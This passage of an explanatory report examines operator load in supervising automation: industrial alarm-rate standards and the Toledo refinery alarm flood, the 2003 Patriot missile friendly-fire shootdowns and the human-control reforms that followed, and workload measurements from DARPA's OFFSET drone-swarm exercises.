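In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA) turned much of the HSE report into a guide, EEMUA 191, which set a target of less than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation. HSE endorsed the guide, and its inspectors may look for evidence that a plant follows it or something equally effective. An American standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009 and became the basis of an international one, IEC 62682. The fourth edition of the EEMUA guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), aligned its terms with the latest standards and added material on remote sites (Plant & Works Engineering, *Good practice for all aspects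 of industrial alarm systems*, 2024). The limits below come from earlier editions and from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2.

The control-system maker Emerson has drawn EEMUA's figures and other guidance together into a set of targets and action limits:

| Measure, per operator | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | more than 3 |
| Average alarms in a day | under 288 | over 432 |
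| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 | more than 10 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | over 5% |
| Low-priority share | about 80% | under 50% |
| Medium-priority share | about 15% | over 25% |
| High-priority share | about 5% | over 15% |

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can deal with them. In practice, a flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes. IChemE counts it as over only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes, so that a rate hovering around ten counts as one long flood rather than several short ones.

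EEMUA also grades the number of alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Fewer than ten is manageable, and 20 to 100 is "hard to cope with". Above 100, operators are very likely to stop using the alarm system. The rate at Milford Haven was about 257 per ten minutes.

### The evidence for ten alarms in ten minutes

EEMUA's figures were originally based on industrial judgement. Honeywell (2005) called them "aggressive" and recorded doubts about whether plants could meet the limit for upsets, but cited a 2004 study by Reising, Downs and Bayn which found that evidence on human cognitive capabilities supported that limit. The equipment maker ABB describes the figures as rough estimates that each control room has to adapt.

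Louisiana State University tested the limits on behalf of the Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant operators and automation vendors. In the first experiment, students handled alarms on a pipeline simulator for ten minutes at a time. Chemical Processing reports that they answered equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but significantly more slowly at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority on the screen reduced the delay.

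The second experiment ran for an hour with refinery operators and pipeline controllers, starting at 15 alarms per ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at that rate and almost 26 seconds at 30 per ten minutes, when alarms began to queue. They kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the rest. Professionals were about twice as fast as students at 20 alarms per ten minutes but no faster at ten, so a plant cannot judge how well its operators would handle an upset by watching them on a quiet shift.

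By the load formula from the first section, ten alarms at 19 seconds each take just over three minutes, a load of about 32%. The limit of ten leaves the operator about two-thirds of the time for diagnosing the fault, adjusting the plant and talking to colleagues. Thirty alarms at 26 seconds each would take 13 minutes, a load of 130% if none of that time is spent waiting. At Milford Haven, 275 alarms at 19 seconds each would have taken 87 minutes, but the two operators had about 21 minutes between them.

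Chemical Processing calls the EEMUA and ISA numbers conservative, but participants in the experiments had nothing to do except answer alarms. A real operator in an upset must also work out what connects the alarms, and the article measures performance by speed, not by whether people found the underlying cause. The experiments support a limit between ten and 30, depending on the operator's other work and the display, but they don't show that ten is an exact safety threshold.

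The average target has less direct support, since the students performed no worse at ten alarms per ten minutes than at one. At one alarm per ten minutes, an operator spends about 3% of their time answering alarms. The reasons for setting the target this low are the operator's other duties and the risk that people will learn to ignore alarms if unimportant ones are frequent.

### How plants reduce the number of alarms

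A plant that wants to meet the limits usually starts by writing an alarm philosophy, a document that sets out what counts as an alarm, how to assign priorities, who may change a setting, and which targets apply. Without it, each engineer who adds equipment can add alarms by their own rules, and adding an alarm takes almost no effort in modern control software.

Engineers then review each alarm, a process called rationalisation. They ask what the operator should do, how much time there is to do it, and what happens if nobody responds. If the only response is to pass the information to somebody else, the message can go directly to that person. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) warns that meeting EEMUA's recommendations may mean cutting alarms tenfold, and that organisations struggle to do this without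 making operators less aware of the plant's condition. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* also objects that alarm reduction has worked less well than its designers expected and can deprive operators of information they use. One answer is to keep the removed messages on a display that operators can consult when they choose.

Operators can disagree about which alarms are useful. Bransby and Jenkinson's survey included a questionnaire in which operators sorted alarms into five categories, from those that needed action to those that were a nuisance. Atkinson had qualified operators use it during simulated upsets, with 13 people rating 28 alarms in one exercise and six people rating 23 in another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.18 in the first exercise and 0.20 in the second. Researchers normally want at least 0.67 before drawing even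 tentative conclusions. Engineers therefore need to define in advance what action each alarm requires, as well as ask operators for their opinions.

The next step is to assign priorities according to the consequences of a missed alarm and the time available to respond. A high-priority label is useful only if it is rare, because operators keep up with urgent alarms by neglecting the others. Guy (2016), in *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, examined the logs of two companies and found that the share of high-priority alarms was five to six times the limit.

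Software can then suppress alarms that add nothing. Several methods deal with repeats:

- A deadband keeps an alarm from clearing until the reading has moved well away from the limit. For example, a high-level alarm might sound at 80% and clear only below 78%, so that a level wavering around 80% triggers one alarm instead of dozens.
- A delay ignores readings that cross the limit for only a moment.
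- Shelving lets an operator hide a known alarm for a set time.

Floods also have a cause that these methods cannot remove. According to Digital Refining's *Alarm floods and plant incidents*, engineers typically configure alarms for a single state, normal running. When a compressor stops, low flow and low pressure downstream are expected, yet each sets off its own alarm. State-based suppression hides the expected alarms once the software detects that the compressor has stopped. But a real fault can look like an expected effect, so engineers have to check that hiding an alarm cannot create a danger.

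The last step is to monitor the alarm rate and correct the worst sources. The industry group HPOG describes a petrochemical plant that averaged one alarm a minute, with nine alarms producing 85% of the activity. Silencing those nine would have cut the rate from ten alarms every ten minutes to 1.5. Because poor settings caused most of the alarms, the example supports the view that overload is a design hazard.

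Measured results are harder to find than advice. The refinery at Milford Haven installed suppression software in 1995, but Process Engineering gives no alarm rates from before and after. Guy's estimate that suppression could remove about 30% of alarms at the companies he studied is a projection from their logs, not a measured reduction.

### How a monthly average hid the Toledo flood

On 20 September 2022, a cloud of flammable vapour ignited at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, and killed two brothers who worked there. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) examined the alarm records in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The refinery had a limit of ten alarms in ten minutes and had met the ISA-18.2 targets in most months that year.

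| Period in 2022 | Average alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.85 | 0.18% |
| March | 8.13 | 1.32% |
| July (restart after maintenance) | 31.17 | 13.13% |
| 19 September | 9.46 | 0.69% |
| 20 September | 254.50 | 68.75% |

During a long upset, an operator opened a valve at 5.41 pm to relieve an overfull drum. Naphtha, a flammable liquid, flowed into another unit, overfilled a tower there and reached a drum meant for fuel gas. Two workers drained it onto the ground, and the vapour ignited at 6.46 pm. The control room had recorded more than 3,700 alarms in 12 hours, with a peak of 281 in ten minutes, according to AIHA (2024), an association of occupational health specialists. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow into the fuel gas drum, a clue to where the liquid was coming from. At 6.30 pm it sounded 22 times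 in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it, and the valve stayed open until 7.04 pm.

Under ISA-18.2, plants assess alarm performance over at least 30 days. The CSB points out that 1% of a month is about 7.2 hours, so a plant can meet the flood target even if one shift has a seven-hour flood. Even at 100 alarms every ten minutes, that flood would add only about one alarm per ten minutes to the monthly average. The Toledo figures show the same effect. If the other 29 days had resembled 19 September, the month including the accident would have averaged 17.6 alarms an hour, and 3% of its ten-minute periods would have had more than ten alarms. Both figures miss the targets, but neither reaches Emerson's action limits of 18 an hour and 5%.

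A cap on the number of alarms in the worst ten minutes would expose the flood, but a brief burst of 11 alarms would count the same as a whole day of hundreds. The CSB therefore asked the standard's publisher to add targets for the number and length of floods, the number of alarms in each, and the peak alarm rate. In December 2024, CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* recorded that the Toledo refinery now analyses floods daily as well as monthly and conducts a review whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. It also reported that rationalisation had "significantly improved" the alarm performance of the console concerned, but gave no figures.

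The CSB concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable, and that operators could then have stopped the naphtha. Nearly half of the 765 alarms in the last 75 minutes came from just six sources. But if each of the 203 sources had sounded only once, the rate would still have been 27 alarms per ten minutes. That is within EEMUA's "hard to cope with" range and close to the rate at which a queue formed in the Louisiana experiment. Shelving alarms also carried a risk, as one operator had shelved two high-level alarms on the tower that was overfilling.

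### What to do when the limit is passed

The ten-alarm limit is a standard for judging a design, and it doesn't stop more alarms from sounding during an upset. Requests would keep coming in much the same way if one event stopped many robotaxis at once. Staff can reduce the load by putting the plant into a safer state. The CSB judged that shutting the Toledo unit down, or circulating its contents without processing them, would probably have allowed people to cope. Operators at Milford Haven had also kept a disturbed unit running for hours. The CSB recommended that the Toledo refinery give employees clear authority to stop unsafe work and train them to use it, especially during alarm floods.

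*Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether real-time data on how operators use the control system can predict whether they will respond correctly to an alarm. Such a prediction could warn a supervisor before an operator makes a mistake. However, plants often lack suitable records, or keep them in a form that makes operators' behaviour hard to analyse.

*OperAItor* (2026) gives language-model agents alarms from a simulated chemical process. The simulation has 22 alarms modelled on ISA-18.2, too few to reproduce a flood like Toledo's. Acknowledging an alarm does not affect the process, and the alarm stays active until the reading has moved back past its limit by a set margin. An agent that acknowledged every alarm at once would therefore leave the faults and the active alarms in place. If conditions keep getting worse, automatic protection intervenes and eventually stops the plant, whether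 or not anyone has responded.

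## Patriot missile crews after the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot crews in the 2003 invasion of Iraq had far fewer decisions to make than the control room operators at Toledo. They fired at 11 targets in 30 days, but two were friendly aircraft, and three airmen died. Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against missiles and aircraft, and its software did most of the finding and engaging of targets. The crews had a minute or less to catch the software's rare mistakes.

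### How a crew worked in 2003

Two people in a control van conducted engagements for each Patriot battery. They reported to a battalion command post, where a tactical director coordinated several batteries. Software classified each object the radar tracked by its flight path and other features, such as whether it answered an electronic query called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). A friendly aircraft's transponder should answer this query automatically.

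Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the system fired in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorised it, whereas in automatic mode it fired unless an operator stopped it. These modes are only one step apart on Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley, Mares and Giammanco reproduce in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). At level five the computer acts if the operator approves, and at level six the operator has a limited time to veto. But if a crew hesitated, the system held fire in semi-automatic mode and launched in automatic mode.

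Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s missile-defence system that the Army built to defend against nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot worked in lower, more crowded airspace, where the software could more easily mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it therefore told crews not to use automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Patriot appeared to succeed, so the Army came to trust the mode, and it then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and trained them less.

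In 2003 the crews' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Major General Michael Vane, who later asked the laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The Army had up to 40 batteries in the field, and if all 40 were on duty throughout, each would have fired about once every 110 days on average. Even if every decision took a full minute, firing decisions would have filled less than a thousandth of one percent of the crews' time. They spent most of the rest monitoring.

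### Two aircraft mistaken for missiles

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado began descending towards an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming at them. The identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply, and the crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, killing both men in the Tornado.

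*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, reports that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither account explains the difference. The inquiry also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. Waiting would have been dangerous, though, if the target had been a real missile.

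After this shootdown, some units put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready", which gave commanders a chance to check again before firing. On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, one battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the command post. A second battery then reported the missile too and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that the matching reports had made everyone more confident.

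The tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptors destroyed a Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post reported that the command post had ordered a launch. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* instead described an order to bring the battery to launch status, which fits Hawley's account. It also reported that soldiers had violated the procedure for doing so.

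The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command said that both batteries had detected the jet and mistaken it for a missile. Hawley writes that radio interference produced a false missile track, and that the interceptor's seeker then found the jet nearby. On either account, the second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because it came from the same kind of radar running the same kind of software.

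### Four kinds of cause

| Cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending aircraft met them | The software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |
| Missing information | The aircraft's IFF had failed, and the battery lacked some IFF codes and a full picture of the airspace | Nobody had independent evidence to set against the two matching reports |
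| Training | Crews learned to fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | The director did not know, or forgot, that a ready launcher would fire |
| Command | The rules let a battery fire alone in self-defence, and planners had not routed aircraft around Patriot's missiles | Standby gave a second look but turned an order to prepare into an order to fire |

In the Tornado shootdown, the missing information came from failures on both sides. The most likely fault on the aircraft was a loss of power to the IFF. This gave no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedure for flying without it. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. According to the British inquiry, a wider view of the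 airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a narrower explanation from Central Command, whose investigators blamed the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British list is more useful for prevention because a transponder can fail on any aircraft. This failure led to two deaths because the classification criteria were broad and the rules allowed an isolated battery to fire.

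In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. The director could have known the launch rules better, but a safer design would also have used separate commands for preparing a launcher and firing it.

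### What the 18% figure counts

The Army Research Laboratory reported that friendly fire made up 18% of Patriot engagements, or two of the 11 by US units. The other nine were against ballistic missiles. The figure leaves out a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

The 18% is a share of the targets Patriot fired on, not of all the friendly aircraft it saw. Patriot fired on two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a tiny error rate per flight could produce a large share of mistaken engagements. The 18% is also not the crews' error rate, because it leaves out any false tracks they rejected.

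Eleven engagements are also a small sample. If they were independent, a standard statistical calculation would put the underlying rate between about 2% and 52%. The total combines two tasks. Of the ten tracks that US units engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were real ballistic missiles. The only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

### The laboratory's inquiry

Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the laboratory in 2004 how the incidents had become almost inevitable. Official boards had already examined the incidents minute by minute. Hawley's team spent most of that summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing experts around Fort Bliss and watching crews train and operate. They then traced the causes back through decisions about design, testing, training and staffing.

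The chain of events began with what the team called "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators without checking whether people could do it. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would catch such errors but never tested this.

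Training and staffing made crews less likely to catch errors. Crews practised fixed drills that rewarded speed, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Vane had complained of a lack of vigilance and an "absolute trust in automation". The team agreed that crews relied on the system too much, but attributed this to what the Army had taught them. Hawley later added that nobody can stay highly alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens, so telling crews to be more vigilant would not solve the problem.

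This was a case study with no comparison group, and its diagnosis was close to what both the general and Hawley already believed. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Some of the evidence came from classified reports that outsiders cannot check. But other inquiries support the main findings. The British board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

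In October 2004 the team made two recommendations:

- The Army should re-examine its automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command, so that soldiers make the final decision to fire.
- It should develop more expert crews and command teams, and reconsider how much expertise a weapon like Patriot requires.

### From recommendations to the PDB-6 test

The new command arrangements included a Fire Coordination Center, modelled on the combat information centres of Navy ships, at the battalion command post. If tests showed that the Center could improve decisions without taking too long, it would take over firing decisions from the two people in the van.

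Engineers also replaced the standby workaround with a feature called Weapon Safe. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that operators using it must explicitly consent to each engagement. If they don't respond, the system holds fire. This protects friendly aircraft, but a real missile may get through if the crew is slow.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, had already gone much further after the second shootdown by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile could arrive before the Air Force gave permission to fire. Patriot fired no more missiles in that campaign, and there were no further ballistic missile attacks.

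The Army tried to fix the software with an upgrade, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6). Between autumn 2005 and summer 2006, a unit trained for a test of the upgrade and the new command arrangements. Hawley reports that the unit completed its training events but did not reach the required performance. The trainers had put too little emphasis on fighting an air battle, set inadequate standards and given poor feedback. During the test, simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent".

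The poor training also undermined the test. If a crew fired on a friendly aircraft, the evaluators could not tell whether the fault lay in the software, the crew's preparation or both. Organisers rewrote or scripted some events to suit what the crews could do, which made the test easier but no more informative.

There was no obvious way to get training problems fixed, even when the findings were clear. When a test exposes a hardware or software fault, the programme manager must produce a plan to correct it before release, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. The evaluator judged it had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training. The request to release PDB-6 mostly left out the human problems, although the Army had concluded in its own evaluation that the upgrade demanded more of operators than the training standard provided.

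The laboratory and the Air Defense School then built a demonstration course for an operational unit, with simulators, new lessons and expert instructors. Armed Forces Journal describes the results as positive but gives no scores or error rates. Units could later buy the extra equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. After a later test, the Pentagon's testing director again found that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

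By 2017 the Army had added oversight to the firing process and put incidents like those of 2003 into its training. Crews also learned how to query the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote that courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still left the job before becoming truly proficient.

### Why few requests did not make the check effective

The load formula in the first section gives Patriot crews almost no load from firing decisions. That average is misleading because nearly all the work fell within a few seconds. A better measure for this kind of decision is the time a proper check takes divided by the time available. If a crew needs 30 seconds to query a track and call the battalion, the ratio is one half using the minute in the British account, and more than three using Hawley's figure of less than ten seconds.

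Reducing the number of requests would not change that ratio. It could even make the crews' check worse, since they would have less practice and each correct engagement would give them more reason to trust the system. Longer warning or quicker access to outside information would help more. Crews still have very little time. In an account quoted in TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*, a young lieutenant defending a base in Qatar against Iranian missiles in June 2025 had about two minutes "to either succeed or fail".

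Time helps a crew only if it has independent information to check the software against. In the Tornado engagement, the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the threat, but the software already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew learned nothing new from it. Data from another radar, or a call to someone who knew where the Tornado was, could have contradicted the software.

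In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) therefore say a crew has "positive human control" only if they reason about whether to fire, rather than simply following the system's recommendation. Weapon Safe guarantees that somebody consents, but not that they have thought about it. Hawley found that officials often considered the requirement for human control met if somebody was sitting at the console.

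### Expert crews or better identification

Hawley argues that crews can judge a doubtful track in seconds only if they understand both the system and the air battle in depth. Such expertise takes years to develop, and the laboratory proposes building it through deliberate practice, meaning repeated work on difficult cases with expert instructors and detailed feedback. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) divides the training into two stages, in which crews first master normal operations and then learn to deal with situations that no drill covers.

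In the second stage, crews need to practice with many kinds of surprise, not just simulations of the 2003 incidents, because the next error may look different. They must also learn when to trust the system as well as when to doubt it. A crew that challenged every alarm might have saved both aircraft but let some of the nine ballistic missiles through. Hawley and Mares also draw on the Navy's research after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The researchers concluded that good decisions depend on expertise that better displays cannot replace, and that crews need to train as teams.

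The Tornado shootdown is one argument for putting better identification first. The British inquiry concluded that a working reply from the aircraft's encrypted IFF would have prevented both the misclassification and the engagement, whatever the crew's training. The Defense Science Board found that this form of IFF had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. The board also called for safe return corridors and better sharing of radar data. These measures remove errors before a crew has to catch them, and they do not depend on how long soldiers stay in a job.

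Better IFF offers less protection against errors like the one in the F/A-18 case. If Hawley is right that the track was false, no aircraft was at that position to answer a query. Better software might reject such tracks, but engineers cannot foresee every source of confusion. The Defense Science Board recommended both technical fixes and more operator control, with training that included surprises, so it disagrees with Hawley mainly about emphasis.

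Hawley's own experience is a reason not to rely on training as the main safeguard. More than a decade after the shootdowns, the Army had not given crews the training he thought they needed, and he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job. He said that expecting people to supervise such a complex system reliably was in many respects unreasonable. It therefore makes sense to fix known identification faults first and to use expert crews for the errors that remain.

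It is still uncertain how far expertise would reduce those errors. The PDB-6 test could not show whether better software was enough, because the crews using it were poorly prepared. A more informative test would have ordinary and expert crews each use the old and new software, and count the friendly aircraft they shot down and the real missiles they missed.

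## One commander and more than 100 robots: DARPA's OFFSET exercises

In a November 2021 OFFSET exercise in a mock town at the Fort Campbell army base, one person at a time directed more than 100 drones and ground robots, some of them simulated. The operator could set many robots to work with a single command, and the robots handled most problems themselves. The operators' estimated workload was moderate most of the time. It exceeded the overload threshold for up to a few minutes at a time, often when equipment failed or an operator had to do by hand what the software normally did.

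### The programme and its two teams

The exercise was the last of six in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2017 to let a small infantry unit use up to 250 robots in a city. Steinquest (2021), in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, quotes the programme manager, Timothy Chung, who did not want "100-250 Soldiers or Marines running around with joysticks in their hands".

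According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), a team led by Raytheon BBN built one complete system, CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), and Northrop Grumman built another, RISE (Rapid Integration Swarming Ecosystem). Their robots searched the town for a target person and tried to get past the defences. Printed codes on walls and boxes stood for hostile fighters, bombs and clues. Some of the codes had radio beacons that could "neutralise" a nearby robot, which then had to stop its task until a simulated medic revived it.

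RISE's operator drew areas and routes on a map and chose what the robots should do there. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a mission that began with nine tactics and 14 sketched elements, enough to deploy every available robot. By the end of the exercise, one operator was controlling 174 physical robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

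That operator had help from a separate commander who decided what the swarm should do, an engineer who diagnosed faulty robots, and a field officer who led the eight or nine people looking after the hardware. The team had settled on these roles partly by finding out how much one person could handle. RISE also did mostly reconnaissance, because its ground robots could not navigate precisely enough to enter buildings. Taranta and colleagues left a user study for later, so RISE shows that one person can issue commands to 174 robots but not how hard the job is.

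### How one command reaches many robots

CCAST called its operator the "swarm commander". In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, the researcher Julie Adams compares the job to that of an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments. CCAST's plays are stored routines called tactics. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describe how a common one, the survey of a building, works:

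1. Before the mission, the team writes a plan made up of tactics and can test it in simulation. During the mission, the commander wears a virtual-reality headset and either starts a stage of the plan or selects a building and orders a survey.
2. A central program, the dispatcher, picks the nearest free drones with the right equipment. Four have forward-facing cameras for the walls, and a fifth has a downward-facing camera for the roof.
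3. Each drone climbs to a random height between 25 and 50 metres, plans its own route, and descends at the building to look for codes.
4. If other robots block its way, the drone hovers and looks for a new route. It flies back to the launch area when it finishes, runs low on battery or is neutralised.
5. The commander follows progress on a three-dimensional map and can stop the tactic, recall robots or order something else.

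CCAST's drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes. If 100 drones each needed one command per 15-minute flight, the commander would have to issue a command every nine seconds. If each command covered five drones, the interval would be 45 seconds. One stage of a plan can also start several surveys at once. The operators in the fan-out experiments dealt with each robot separately, so they could not reduce the number of commands in these ways.

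The commander saves the most time by letting the dispatcher choose the robots. Naming them individually gives more control but takes longer. Most problems that the commander leaves unanswered only cause delays, because a blocked drone keeps trying until its battery runs low and then flies back.

### What still needed the commander

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe several situations that the robots and the dispatcher could not handle alone:

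- **New stages:** The commander started each stage of the plan, after checking that people in the launch area were at a safe distance.
- **New information:** The commander could not edit the plan during a mission, so a newly discovered threat usually called for new tactics.
- **Long blockages:** If a robot stayed stuck, the commander could "nudge" it a set distance, recall it or give it another goal.
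- **Precise positions:** Some targets required several robots to be within radio range at the same moment.
- **Unreliable assignment:** When the dispatcher might pick the wrong robots, the commander had to select them one by one.
- **System failures:** After a network failure, the team restarted the system and the commander issued the tactics again.

CCAST's commander also had help from other people, who swapped batteries, watched for accidents and walked through the launch area to revive drones. A team member sometimes told the commander which tactics to issue.

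### How the researchers estimated workload

The study covered two commanders over 12 shifts, eight at the mock town and four in a hotel conference room, where the team used only simulated robots because of rain. Both commanders had helped develop the system and been on the project since 2017. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked them to rate their stress, fatigue and five kinds of workload (cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical) from 1 to 7.

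Sensors provided a second, more frequent measure. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks turned 30-second stretches of this data into estimates of cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. Adams and colleagues gave each kind equal weight and calculated a total every five seconds:

estimated workload = 100 × (measured parts + assumed values for missing parts) / 70.4

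The figure of 70.4 is the highest total in a model of an earlier laboratory task, in which people supervised one simulated aircraft. The trained networks and the assumed values also came from that task. A total of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. Both thresholds came from earlier laboratory work, and the upper one matched the threshold in a standard workload-modelling program.

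Visual workload was always one of the missing parts, because the headset had no eye tracker. The researchers used an average value instead, so that part of the estimate was the same for a commander struggling to follow dozens of symbols as for one looking at an empty map. The threshold of 60 also had no direct link to the commanders' performance, and the study did not test whether they made more mistakes above it than below it.

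### When workload passed the threshold

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, which is about 31 minutes in 17 hours. None were in the underload range. The table gives the number of robots in the briefing before each shift and the share of estimates in the overload range.

| Shift, November 2021 | Physical robots | Simulated robots | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
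| 11th, 15:00 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 11th, 18:00 | 0 | up to 93 | 0% |
| 12th | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14th | up to 93 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16th | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | up to 118 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 (two commanders, one measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

Overload did not rise steadily with the number of robots, and the highest share of overload came in a shift with only 26 simulated robots. Because tasks and conditions varied so much, the table can't rule out an effect from the number of robots, but the records of individual shifts point to other causes.

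The longest overload, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, when hardly any physical robots were moving. The radio network had been failing since the start of the shift. The team restarted the system with 30 simulated robots, and the commander kept trying to issue tactics that did not go through.

The shift on 16 November had the most overload estimates, 127. Visitors were watching for the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. The commander would normally have let blocked robots free themselves, but stepped in early to get them moving. In those 35 minutes, 16% of estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5% afterwards. The highest estimate of the exercise came seven minutes into the shift, while the commander was trying to work out which drones were still blocked, and whether others were coming back because they had finished or because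 a simulated enemy had neutralised them.

Some of this may have been stress. Later in the same shift, the estimate of physical workload reached the overload range although the commander was not very active, probably because stress and fatigue affect heart rate and breathing. The commanders' own accounts differ from the estimates. The commander with 263 of the 377 overload estimates did not recall overload affecting performance. The other commander, with 114, reported feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the dispatcher to choose robots. On one shift the dispatcher would assign real and simulated drones to the same task, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people in the launch area. The same commander described "flying blind" when position reports arrived at least half a minute late.

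*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios*, a 2026 study with 18 volunteers, found a similar pattern. Heart rate and skin response indicated less pressure when the robots completed their subtasks unaided, and more when a subtask failed and the volunteer had to return to the language model that did the planning. This suggests that making robots fail less often may reduce an operator's load more than using fewer robots.

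### Whether one person supervised 100 robots

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", but both counts above 100 included simulated robots. On 16 November, the commander used 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes, and the count reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated ones. On 17 November, more than 100 simulated robots had tasks at once. Simulated robots could not get blocked and always carried out their tactics, so they gave the commander fewer problems than real ones.

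Two commanders shared the shift with the most robots and split the town between them. One found the work easier, but the other found it harder because they had to coordinate. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that a single operator of Raytheon's system controlled 130 physical and 30 simulated drones. No single-commander shift in the study's tables matches those numbers.

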